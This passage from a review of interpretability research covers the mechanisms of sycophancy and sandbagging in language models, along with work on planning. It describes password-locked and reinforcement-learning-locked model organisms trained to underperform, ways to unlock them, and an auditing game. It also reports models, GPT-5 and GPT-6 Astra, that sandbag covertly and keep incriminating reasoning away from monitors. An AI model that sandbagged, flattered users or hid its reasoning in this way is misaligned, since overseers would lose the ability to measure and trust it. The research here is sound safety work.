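Simple copying could also explain the model's answer. The user writes "I believe the answer is (B)" and the prefilled reply begins "I believe the answer is (". An induction head would produce "B" by copying it from the user's sentence, whether or not the phrase expressed anyone's opinion.

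To test for this, Chen and colleagues scored every head on repeated sequences of random tokens, where an induction head should attend to the right place and copy what it finds. None of Llama's ten main opinion heads met both criteria. They also rewrote the opinions to share no content words with the answer. For example, the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" instead of naming it. With the rewritten opinions, the early heads' effects correlated at 0.86 with those in the original format, and eight of the top ten heads were the same.

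Another test moved a head's output from one question into an unrelated one. Moving a retrieval head's output made the first question's wrong answer noticeably more likely on the second question. Moving an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect. This suggests that opinion heads carry something like a pointer to one of the answers in their own prompt, which means little in another prompt, and that later layers look up what it points to.

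Mostly the same heads mattered when the questions had no lettered options. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words, the correlation with the multiple-choice results was 0.85, and again eight of the top ten heads matched. The researchers took each wrong opinion from the model's own next-best guesses and had another language model check that it was plausible and really different from the right answer. They still measured only the first token of each answer, comparing the logit for the right answer's first token with that for the wrong answer's, and discarded questions where the two answers began alike. The result therefore extends to short answers, where the first token usually determines the rest, but not to longer responses such as a page of advice.

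### "Are you sure?"

Users often push back without proposing an answer of their own. Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of pushback after the model had answered correctly. When the user proposed a specific wrong answer, the opinion heads already identified accounted for most of the effect. Head effects correlated at 0.73 with the single-turn results, and eight of the top ten heads were the same. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", head effects correlated at just 0.27 with those in the specific-answer condition, and only four of the top ten heads were the same.

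A probe found the model's original, correct answer in several of the heads that mattered only under vague doubt. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer, which lets the model give a different one. This fits the patching result, since restoring the heads' earlier outputs brought the correct answer back, but the probe does not show what the heads do with the answer. The finding also rests on two models. Gemma changed its answer under vague doubt on only 0.8% of the questions it could answer correctly, which left 12 examples, too few to analyse.

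In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of pushback without restricting the answer to a letter or a first token. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B answered questions about common misconceptions in free text, the user expressed doubt, and the models answered again. A language model graded both answers as correct or incorrect. The target was a yes-or-no label on a whole reply. The researchers could not trace gradients back from this label, but they could use it to train probes and to count how often an intervention worked.

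Probes on the residual stream separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic examples with up to 99.6% accuracy in Gemma, yet steering there had little effect. Among attention heads, only a few in the middle layers carried the signal, and steering those worked best. It reduced the share of correct answers that Gemma abandoned from 40.7% to 34.4%, and Llama's share from 51.7% to 25.0%. Adding random vectors to attention heads also lowered Llama's share, to 42.7%, so part of its improvement may come from disturbing the model in any way. Llama's gains were smaller on other question sets. On MMLU, steering lowered its share from 63.9% to 58.8%, and an instruction to stay truthful did just as well, at 58.3%.

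The influential heads attended particularly to the user's expression of doubt and to the model's own apology. In one example, the model correctly answered that *Tyrannosaurus rex* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*, then retracted the answer when challenged. After steering, it kept the correct answer but still opened with "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies." The grader assessed only factual accuracy, so it counted the reply as correct despite the apology, though a reader might find it just as obsequious as before.

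### One name for several behaviours

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) examines whether agreeing with a false claim and flattering the person who made it have the same cause. It compares three behaviours. Agreeing with a user who claims that 18 − 12 is 5 is sycophantic agreement, agreeing with one who says 6 is genuine agreement, and adding "You are brilliant" in either case is sycophantic praise. The researchers used only problems that the model could solve without a suggested answer. They calculated a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the model's average activations without the behaviour from its average activations with it.

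In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, an Alibaba model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity was 0.07. The direction for praise was close to unrelated to both in all layers. Steering also separated the behaviours. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the more affected of the other two behaviours changed by 1.0 point. The separation was less clean for praise in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

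These results imply that a method that stops a model from changing its answer letter may leave its compliments intact. They also explain why steering sycophancy with a single direction, as in work on persona vectors, can still work. A direction built from mixed examples overlaps with several distinct ones. The evidence is weaker for praise than for agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues themselves inserted the compliments into the answers, used a trained classifier to count compliments after steering, and did not distinguish deserved from undeserved praise.

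Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by motive instead. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to play three characters, who agree out of warmth, to win approval, or for fear of conflict. Each character faced the same 948 awkward situations, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading quarterly results. From layer 14 on, probes could tell the three characters apart perfectly. A language model that read only the replies identified the correct condition, out of five, 57.8% of the time.

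The probe could have separated the characters perfectly just by detecting which instructions the model had read, because each character came with its own paragraph of them. When situations designed to produce each motive replaced the characters, accuracy was still 96.7%, though Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect regularities in the wording of the situations. They also found that removing the directions specific to each motive had less than 7% of the effect of disabling the whole layer. The model may therefore represent the three characters differently without relying much on those differences when it replies.

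In their ablations of attention heads, removing head 12 in layer 26 barely changed the output, even though its attention shifted more than any other head's when the model played a sycophantic character. Head 7 in layer 30 was unremarkable on all six measures of attention, but ablation showed that it was the head most specific to sycophancy. The finding by Genadi and colleagues that influential heads attend to the user's doubt is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't show that attending to the doubt causes the model to give way. Even though the ablation study examined open-ended replies, it measured causal effect by how much removing a head changed the probabilities of the reply's first token.

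### Questions with no correct letter

A researcher could turn the business plan into a multiple-choice question by asking whether the user should go ahead, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The model might choose (B) and then, if allowed to write more, write three paragraphs of praise with a mild reservation at the end. The choice of letter would be easy to trace, but it would leave out most of what made the original reply sycophantic. (B) may also be the wrong answer, since some risky plans are worth trying.

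Opinions are the simplest case of this problem, and comparing a model's answers to opposite claims can partly solve it. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) told Llama-3-8B that the user thought cats were better than dogs and asked whether it agreed, yes or no. A separate prompt reversed the claim. A model that agrees with both claims is following the user. The reversed prompt also prevents false positives. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it rejected the reverse at a similar rate, so it was expressing a stable preference.

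Buchan then built a steering direction from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing. Steering with it reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, but also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. A test that used only false statements would have missed the second effect. Buchan's direction mixed sycophantic agreement with agreement on true statements, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each. This may be why they could change one and largely spare the other.

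The format produced much of the sycophancy. Buchan's prompt told the model that it was a friend having a casual conversation and should not give a balanced analysis. With that framing, the model agreed with 93% of the claims on the sycophantic topics, compared with 5% with a neutral framing. A forced choice can therefore create the behaviour that researchers want to measure, especially when the instructions rule out the answer the model would otherwise give.

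The mechanism for factual questions may also apply to opinions in some models but not others. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected full replies in which a model either gave way under pushback or held its position, on both factual claims and matters of opinion. GPT-5 labelled the replies, and a human who checked 100 of them agreed with 88% of the labels. They then trained probes on one kind of sycophancy and tested them on the other, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on factual cases scored 0.91 on opinions in Gemma-3-12B, but only 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues found their small set of opinion heads in this Llama model, so those heads may not explain much of its deference on questions of taste or politics. Baez and colleagues caution that differences between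 their two datasets may account for some of the gap.

Measuring flattery requires a standard for how much praise is appropriate. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2026) measures praise against the quality of the user's contribution and the ability expected of that user. "Excellent work" might suit a child's first poem but not a routine email from a professional writer. This method matched human judgements much better than asking a language model directly whether a reply was sycophantic. The paper also found excessive praise far more often in social and interpretive conversations than in objective reasoning, so the science questions that suit circuit analysis are a poor place to look for it.

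Social sycophancy is the excessive affirmation of a user's feelings, choices and view of a situation. In the main mechanistic study of it, *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) examined what a model assumes about the user before it starts to reply, instead of using a target token. They asked models to estimate, for example, how far a user was seeking emotional support or information. They then trained probes to predict these estimates from a model's activations on the user's message, and steered the model along the resulting directions as it wrote.

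Language model judges rated the replies from 1 to 5 on three measures taken from the ELEPHANT benchmark: whether a reply validates the user's perspective, whether it hedges its advice, and whether it accepts a doubtful premise. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support made replies more validating and less direct. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information made them less validating and slightly less likely to accept the premise. Contrary to one prediction, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity led to more hedging. Cheng and colleagues also tried steering with probes trained directly on the sycophancy ratings. This worked about as well but lowered the general quality of the replies much more, as scored by a separate model.

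Steering these assumptions had only weak and inconsistent effects on factual sycophancy. A model may change a chemistry answer and reassure someone about a quarrel for different reasons, which could explain this result. Cheng and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that more accurate assumptions about the user cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. They also note that their directions may track features of the language that accompany the assumptions, rather than the assumptions themselves.

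All of this depends on the judges, which have trouble with distinctions that people make easily. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) found that judges sometimes counted sympathy for another person in the user's story as validation of the user. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) instructs its judge to separate approval of an action from sympathy with the person. Telling the woman with the business plan that her nerves are understandable would not count as endorsing her decision to quit her job, but going straight to marketing tips would, because advice that builds on a decision implies that the decision is reasonable.

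A low score can also reflect a bad reply. *FIGS* (2026) notes that the surest way to do well on all three ELEPHANT measures is to leave out any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, issue commands and challenge the premise. The researchers instructed a model to reply this way to 200 requests for advice or support, chosen because some acknowledgement would be natural. ELEPHANT does not penalise such coldness, so *FIGS* adds a score for whether the amount of validation suits the situation. If steering lowers a validation score, researchers need a measure like this to tell whether replies have become more honest or ruder.

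Selective emphasis is harder to measure than praise or validation. A reply to the business plan could mention every relevant fact without complimenting the user, yet devote five paragraphs to the size of the market and half a sentence to the user's savings. A judge looking for challenges to the premise might count that half-sentence as one. Comparing the reply with what the model writes when a stranger submits the same plan could expose the imbalance, but researchers would then have to explain a difference between two pages of text.

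## Sandbagging studied by switching it on and off

A model is sandbagging when it scores lower than it would if it tried, but an evaluator normally sees only the score it gets. A model that fails a chemistry test on purpose can choose the same wrong answer letters as a model that knows no chemistry, so the letters make poor target tokens.

Researchers therefore build model organisms that give them both scores. The most common kind is the password-locked model, which Greenblatt and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its developers train it to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password. Anyone with the password can measure what the model can do, and prompts with and without the password form a contrast pair.

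### Four kinds of lock

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, used such pairs to find where in the network a model turns a cue to underperform into a wrong answer. They worked with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions from grade-school science, and installed four kinds of lock:

| Lock | How the researchers installed it | Honest condition | Locked condition |
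|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | No training | Instruction to answer correctly | Instruction to give a wrong answer while appearing to try |
| Password | Fine-tuning on 240 questions, with right answers after the password and wrong ones without it | Password, then question | Question alone |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for right answers normally and for wrong ones after an evaluation notice | Question alone | Evaluation notice, then question |
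| Circuit-broken | A password lock, then retraining that disrupts the middle layers when the password is absent | Password, then question | Question alone |

Because training runs differ, the researchers trained each of the last three locks five times on each model. Adding one prompted version per model made 48 organisms. Only the text before the question changes between the two conditions. For the reinforcement-learning lock, the tests used a wording of the evaluation notice that the model had not seen in training.

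### Resetting one coordinate

Tan and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt for 40 questions, each in both conditions. At every layer they averaged the honest vectors, averaged the locked vectors, and took the difference:

sandbagging axis = (honest mean − locked mean) / length of that difference

Dividing by the length leaves a direction of length 1. Any activation then has a coordinate along the axis, a single number for how far it points that way. The edit runs the model in its locked condition and resets this number to its honest average:

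edited activation = activation + (honest average coordinate − current coordinate) × axis

Suppose the honest average is 6 and the coordinate on some locked question is −3. The edit adds 9 units along the axis and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The researchers apply it at every token position in one layer.

They score the result by how much of the lost accuracy comes back:

recovery = (edited accuracy − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

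If a model has an accuracy of 0.90 when honest, 0.20 when locked and 0.87 after the edit, recovery is 0.67 / 0.70, or 0.96. The formula is the same as for the normalised logit difference, with accuracy in place of logits. It measures a behaviour over a whole test, so researchers need not choose which wrong letter to trace. However, it is unreliable when the lock barely lowers accuracy. One circuit-broken Llama lost only 5 points on a second set of questions, and its recovery on that set was −2.40.

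### The window rule

The edit works at some layers and fails at others. Tan and colleagues explain this with a simple causal model. Early layers detect the missing password or the evaluation notice and write the result onto the axis. A later layer reads the axis together with the rest of the residual stream and commits to an answer, which it writes into the other dimensions. They compare the axis to a sticky note on an exam sheet. If someone wipes the note too early, the model writes on it again. If someone wipes it too late, the wrong letter is already on the page. An edit should therefore work only in a window:

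last sandbagging write ≤ edited layer ≤ first answer commit

They estimated the first limit by measuring how much each layer writes onto the axis and taking the layer with the largest write. For the second, they didn't use the axis, but compared pairs of runs that ended in the same letter with pairs that ended in different letters. Before the model settles on an answer, the runs in both kinds of pair are about equally far apart. Afterwards, runs that end in the same letter are closer together. They took the layer where this changes most sharply as the point where the model commits to an answer.

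In one password-locked Llama, the largest write came at layer 15 and the commit came at about layer 22. A single edit at any layer from 11 to 19 recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Tan and colleagues counted a run as a success if one edit, at a layer they had chosen on separate questions, achieved a recovery of at least 70%. Excluding the circuit-broken models, 28 of 33 runs succeeded, with a median recovery of 96%. The edit opened all three prompted locks, 12 of 15 password locks and 13 of 15 reinforcement-learning locks. When they reused the same axes and layers on OpenBookQA, a different set of science questions, 25 of the 33 runs succeeded and the median recovery fell to 82%.

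Some of the failures fit the rule. In one Qwen model with a reinforcement-learning lock, the writes continued to layer 26, past the commit at about layer 24, so the window was empty. Editing one layer recovered 44%, editing five recovered 76%, and editing every layer in the tested range recovered 95%. One password-locked Mistral model wrote onto the axis and settled on its answer gradually over the same fifteen layers, and editing every layer recovered only 16%. In 11 of the 33 runs, however, editing every layer recovered less than editing the single chosen one.

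The evidence is better for the start of the window than for its end. Across the 33 runs, the layer with the largest write predicted the best layer to edit with a correlation of 0.84, and in the median run the best layer came one layer later. But in three of the password-locked Mistrals, a single edit unlocked the model only at layers between 27 and 30, although the estimated commit was at layer 16 or 19. Under the rule, edits that late should fail. The estimate of the commit may be poor in those models, in which case an auditor cannot use it to predict where edits will stop working.

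### Why circuit-broken models need a different intervention

Circuit breaking retrains a model to push its internal representations away from their original values, which these organisms do at every middle layer whenever the password is absent. Each of those layers rewrites the whole residual stream, so editing one coordinate cannot restore the honest state, and the next layer would disrupt it again. The single edit failed at every layer in all 15 circuit-broken models, with a median recovery of 2%.

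Tan and colleagues then intervened on attention. At each layer, every token position produces a key, which later positions use to compute how much to attend to it, and a value, which they copy in proportion to that attention. Later positions receive information about the password only through these keys and values. The researchers ran the model on the password, stored its keys and values at every layer, and inserted them while the model processed a question without the password. Every layer then computed as if the password were in the prompt, which prevented the disruption from starting.

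Recovery was 100% on both the password locks and the circuit-broken models. Tan and colleagues prove that recovery must be complete, apart from rounding errors. At the first layer, the question tokens attend to the same keys and values as in the honest run, so they produce the same output, and the same argument applies to each later layer. This makes the result less impressive, because the intervention amounts to giving the model its password by another route. The honest condition had already shown that the ability was intact.

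Replaying wrong passwords was more informative, because it showed that the models had apparently learned to respond to strings of roughly the same form as the true password, "DEPLOYMENT-7731" between vertical bars. Changing the digits to 0000, or using the unrelated string "GALVANIZE-9137" between bars, worked about as well, while leaving out the bars lowered recovery to 60–70%. By the same proof, replaying a wrong password has the same effect as typing it into the prompt, so an auditor could have discovered that similar strings work without using the models' activations.

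### Steering, noise and attention heads

An earlier attempt to undo sandbagging by steering recovered much less. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instructed Llama-3.3-70B to sandbag on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered the model with either directions from probes that distinguish tests from real use or features from a sparse autoencoder, and measured recovery with the same formula.

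The probe directions recovered less than 5% of the gap. The best feature recovered 25%, bringing accuracy to about 26%. But a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 21%, so disturbing the model in any way may account for much of the best feature's effect. Adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in deployment recovered 83%.

Two differences could explain why Tan and colleagues did so much better. Nguyen and colleagues used directions for recognising a test, rather than the difference between honest and sandbagging runs. They also added a fixed amount along a direction instead of setting the coordinate to a chosen value.

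*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), a companion paper from Tan's group, shows why the second difference can matter. One password-locked model had a coordinate of −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. As the researchers raised the coordinate, accuracy stayed low until about three-fifths of the way and then rose steeply, so a push that stops short of that point achieves almost nothing. Across eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion parameters, setting the coordinate to its honest value at five layers recovered 94 to 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning on correct answers. Setting it to zero recovered 6 to 101%, depending on the model.

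Tice and colleagues proposed in 2024 to add random noise to a model's weights, and Nguyen and colleagues credit them with revealing hidden capabilities this way in both prompted and password-locked models. The method is attractive because an evaluator needs no direction, password or honest examples. If the noise disrupts the underperformance more than the underlying ability, the noised model scores higher than the original.

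Noise has since had mixed results on prompted sandbagging and poor results on password locks. Le and colleagues found that it recovered at most 3% of the gap in their eleven models. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested noise on models they had instructed to sandbag on general-knowledge questions. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B by 29 points but lowered that of GPT-OSS-20B by 1 point. In two password-locked versions of Mistral, accuracy stayed near 16% with noise but rose above 50% with five worked examples in the prompt.

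Niyigaba and colleagues focused on how attention heads work together. They grouped heads whose outputs varied together across 400 questions and found that sandbagging weakened the links within groups in all four models they tested. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered some of the missing accuracy and lowered accuracy in the honest condition by at most 1.25 points. Combining this with five worked examples in the prompt raised the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 20% to 47%. The findings are useful for choosing where to intervene, but the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown a causal relationship between the weakened links and sandbagging.

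### An audit without the password

Tan and colleagues had honest runs to copy from, which evaluators would not have in a real evaluation. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested that situation at the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team tried to identify which ones were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had trained them.

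Two of the models were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that the red team had trained to sandbag by imitating the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. One, called Cedar, underperformed on most tasks unless a password, a string of unused special tokens, came before the prompt. The other, called Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its password was indenting the tool descriptions by two spaces instead of the usual four.

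The three harmless models included decoys. One overused double negatives and another switched languages while reasoning. The third was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing, so that it looked like a larger model performing badly.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. To win, it had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to each harmless one. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit to deploy. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because they resembled those of a real weaker model. A probe for deception gave Cedar high scores, but similar probes also responded to double negatives in other models, so the blue team did not rely on the result.

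In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. The team fine-tuned them on a single correct solution from a stronger model and measured how much their scores rose. This exposed Cedar, whose performance rose above what its password unlocked, and helped clear one harmless model. But the team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges and lowered its suspicion of Oak, so it finished with two correct out of five.

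Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The recovery formula gives a value of about 2.7, so the training did more than undo the lock. One of the harmless models also gained 10 points on difficult science questions. An evaluator who sees such a gain cannot tell how much of it is hidden ability and how much is ordinary improvement, because she does not have the honest score that the formula requires. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, but are more cautious about using it for detection.

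The experiment had one blue team and only ten model organisms, five of them from an easier trial round, so its results do not give a general detection rate. But they show that a password-locked model can be hard to identify even when it is easy to unlock.

### From installed locks to unprompted sandbagging

It is also debatable whether these locked models are sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers often read intention into behaviour that had simpler explanations. The word "sandbagging" implies that a model hides an ability because doing so serves some goal. But van der Weij and colleagues, whose study brought the term into AI research, had instructed or trained their models to underperform. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the results are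 compatible with the simpler hypothesis that "AI models tend to follow user instructions where possible".

This objection applies to much of the work on locks. Tan and colleagues told some models to answer wrongly and trained others by rewarding wrong answers. When locked, 10 of the 15 models with a reinforcement-learning lock gave the same letter for every test question, which would be a poor way to hide an ability. Their "sandbagging axis" may only separate right answers from wrong ones given on cue. A natural control would be to ask a model openly for a wrong answer, perhaps to help a teacher write a quiz. If the same axis controlled that answer, it would have little to do with concealment.

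The reason a model underperforms affects whether the methods carry over, though it may not matter to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues take roughly that evaluator's view and describe conditional underperformance as an imperfect proxy for strategic underperformance. Le and colleagues found that an axis from grade-school science could unlock hidden knowledge of hazardous biology when the type of lock was the same. However, an axis from a prompted lock recovered about 0% of the gap in a fine-tuned lock on the same base model. A model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might use yet another direction, and finding it would require examples of that model behaving honestly.

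Tan and colleagues scored only the answer letter, and sandbagging can be harder to undo in longer answers. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model sandbag in free text. In three of the four usable runs, no edit restored its performance while keeping the text fluent. They attribute this to suppression spread over the generated tokens instead of appearing at one answer token. They also tested a circuit-broken model that another group had released. Their edit recovered 89% of the gap when judged by the answer letter, but much of the text was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when only coherent answers were counted. On code, the edit recovered 92 to 105% of the gap in how many programs passed their tests in three password-locked models specialised for programming, but only 39% in a general model.

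An agent on a long task can also underperform without giving a wrong answer. If a developer asks it to look for security flaws, it might stop searching early or neglect the most promising part of the code. It may never commit to failure at a single point, which would leave no window in which to edit. The agent also has to recognise when underperforming would serve its purpose. *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging* notes that experiments with prompted sandbagging leave out this step. The reinforcement-learning locks include a small part of it, since those models had to recognise an unfamiliar evaluation notice, but the notice explicitly stated that an evaluation was in progress.

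Some studies give models a reason to sandbag and leave them to decide whether and how to do it. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal, and that goals in the system prompt strongly affected its deceptive behaviour. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that cues about the consequences of an evaluation can produce sandbagging without any trained lock, and that automatically optimised prompts produce much more of it than handwritten ones. Sandbagging in these studies is closer to strategy than it is in password-locked models, although the researchers still supply the motive or search for the most effective wording.

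*Propensities Please* (2026) measures sandbagging on 135 data-analysis tasks that a model carries out as an agent. The system prompt says that a high score would lead to changes that stop the model from pursuing its goal, and that it should therefore underperform covertly. A task counts as sandbagged only if the answer is wrong and another language model judges from the whole transcript that the error was deliberate. This measure does not require knowing what the model would have scored honestly, but it does depend on the transcript, including the model's written reasoning, revealing the intention.

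That assumption is becoming less safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sandbag undetected when testers push it to evade monitoring. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, the card also says OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch" covert sandbagging. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked. To check this, OpenAI would need to know how well Astra can do those tasks when it tries.

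## Planning defined by what it causes

Recent studies define planning by what a plan should cause. They look for a representation of a later word, change it, and see what happens to the text in between. They use this definition because the word "rabbit" at the end of a couplet does not by itself show planning, and researchers cannot turn planning on and off to compare the results, as they can with abilities they have hidden behind a password.

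### Why decoding a future word is not enough

Earlier studies often trained a probe on the activations at one position to predict a word that the model would write several tokens later, and took success as a sign of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a counterexample. Suppose a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict "10" from the activations at "4", because the current number determines all the later ones. But the model only has to add two each time, so the probe can succeed without the model working towards "10".

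Hanna and Ameisen also re-examined a kind of result that earlier work had counted as planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe at the end of the request predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a request that had produced a different animal. In every model they tested, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other animal, and most kept the original one. The models may also have stored their choice at other positions, which this test did not change. But the words before the animal did little to prepare for it. For example, one story introduced "a small, curious fox", but those words would have suited a mouse just as well.

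Hanna and Ameisen therefore say that a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word, and not merely as the very next token.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make room for it.

A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" might meet only the condition for forward planning. It might already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin", but it would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

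### The word before "accountant"

Backward planning is easiest to test when a small word depends on a larger one that follows it. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the text "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun, and "an" is right only because of the noun to come. The plan therefore has a target token, "an", whose logit can be measured before the planned word appears and compared with the logit for "a", much as "Mary" was compared with "John".

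The researchers used transcoders to draw attribution graphs for this choice in five Qwen-3 models of different sizes. In the 14-billion-parameter (14B) model, the job description activated features for "accountant", which then activated other features that raised the logit of "an". The "accountant" features were ordinary features for that word, with no special role in planning.

The full test had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 called for "an". For each article, the researchers measured recall, the share of cases calling for that article in which the model chose it. All the models had a recall above 0.8 for "a", but this shows little, because a model can achieve it by always choosing "a". The 0.6B and 1.7B models did that, so their recall for "an" was zero. Recall for "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models and passed 0.8 only at 14B.

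The smaller models often computed what should come later. In another task, a model had to complete "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is", because one dog remains. Small models wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They did the subtraction, but the result didn't influence the verb. The 8B and 14B models chose "is" every time it was needed.

To test whether the planning features caused the choice of article, Hanna and Ameisen first searched automatically for features that were active just before the article and represented the planned noun. When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model should have chosen "an" but didn't, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a".

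Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models. This suggests that they have much the same mechanism as the 14B model but do not always activate it. When they wrongly chose "a", far fewer planning features were active than when they correctly chose "an".

As a control, the researchers repeated both tests on the same number of randomly chosen features. Setting those to zero occasionally did some harm, but boosting them did not improve the choice of article.

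Another possibility was that the "accountant" features add directly to the logit for "an", favouring the right article without the model first working out what the noun requires. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed, so that only direct effects on the output remained. Setting the planning features to zero then did less damage, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Much of their influence must therefore pass through other features, such as the ones that promote "an".

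The model may treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case choosing "an" is just starting to write it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found similar results. The mechanism does not extend to every comparable task. In Spanish, where a noun's gender determines whether "el" or "la" comes before it, recall for "la" never exceeded 0.6. The researchers found few planning features there, and changing them had little effect. They conclude that models learn planning piecemeal, starting where it most improves their predictions.

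Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found a similar effect on articles in all 23 models they tested, from 1B to 32B parameters. They asked questions whose answer was, for example, "an eye", and steered the model towards "heart" at the question mark. The models then used "an" less often and "a" more often. This need not conflict with the failure of the smallest Qwen-3 models, because steering supplies a representation of the noun, while the recall test requires the model to form one by itself. The two smallest Qwen-3 models seldom had any planning features active.

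### "Rabbit" and "habit"

In the "accountant" example, the plan reaches only one word beyond the next. A rhyming couplet can require a longer plan. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to features at the line break, which included features for both "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, with cues from sound and meaning combining at the end of the line.

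They tested forward planning by changing those features. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, which changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

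The evidence for backward planning came from a word in the middle of the line. Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph with "like" as the target token and found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to "like a". "Like" is therefore evidence of planning in the same way as "an" in the "accountant" example. Injections also changed whole lines. In a poem that began with the silver moon casting its gentle light, injecting "green" produced the next line "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

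Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3, using 985 opening lines. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, but its graphs mostly looked different from those of Claude 3.5 Haiku. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed," it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a plan when it began this line. Towards the end, features for an approaching line ending became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. This carried over the sound of "stayed", which led to "laid".

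The researchers then weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line changed too, but this doesn't show that they led up to the new rhyme. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the altered second lines and had the model complete them while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the altered lines had led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after them, but it did so about equally often after both.

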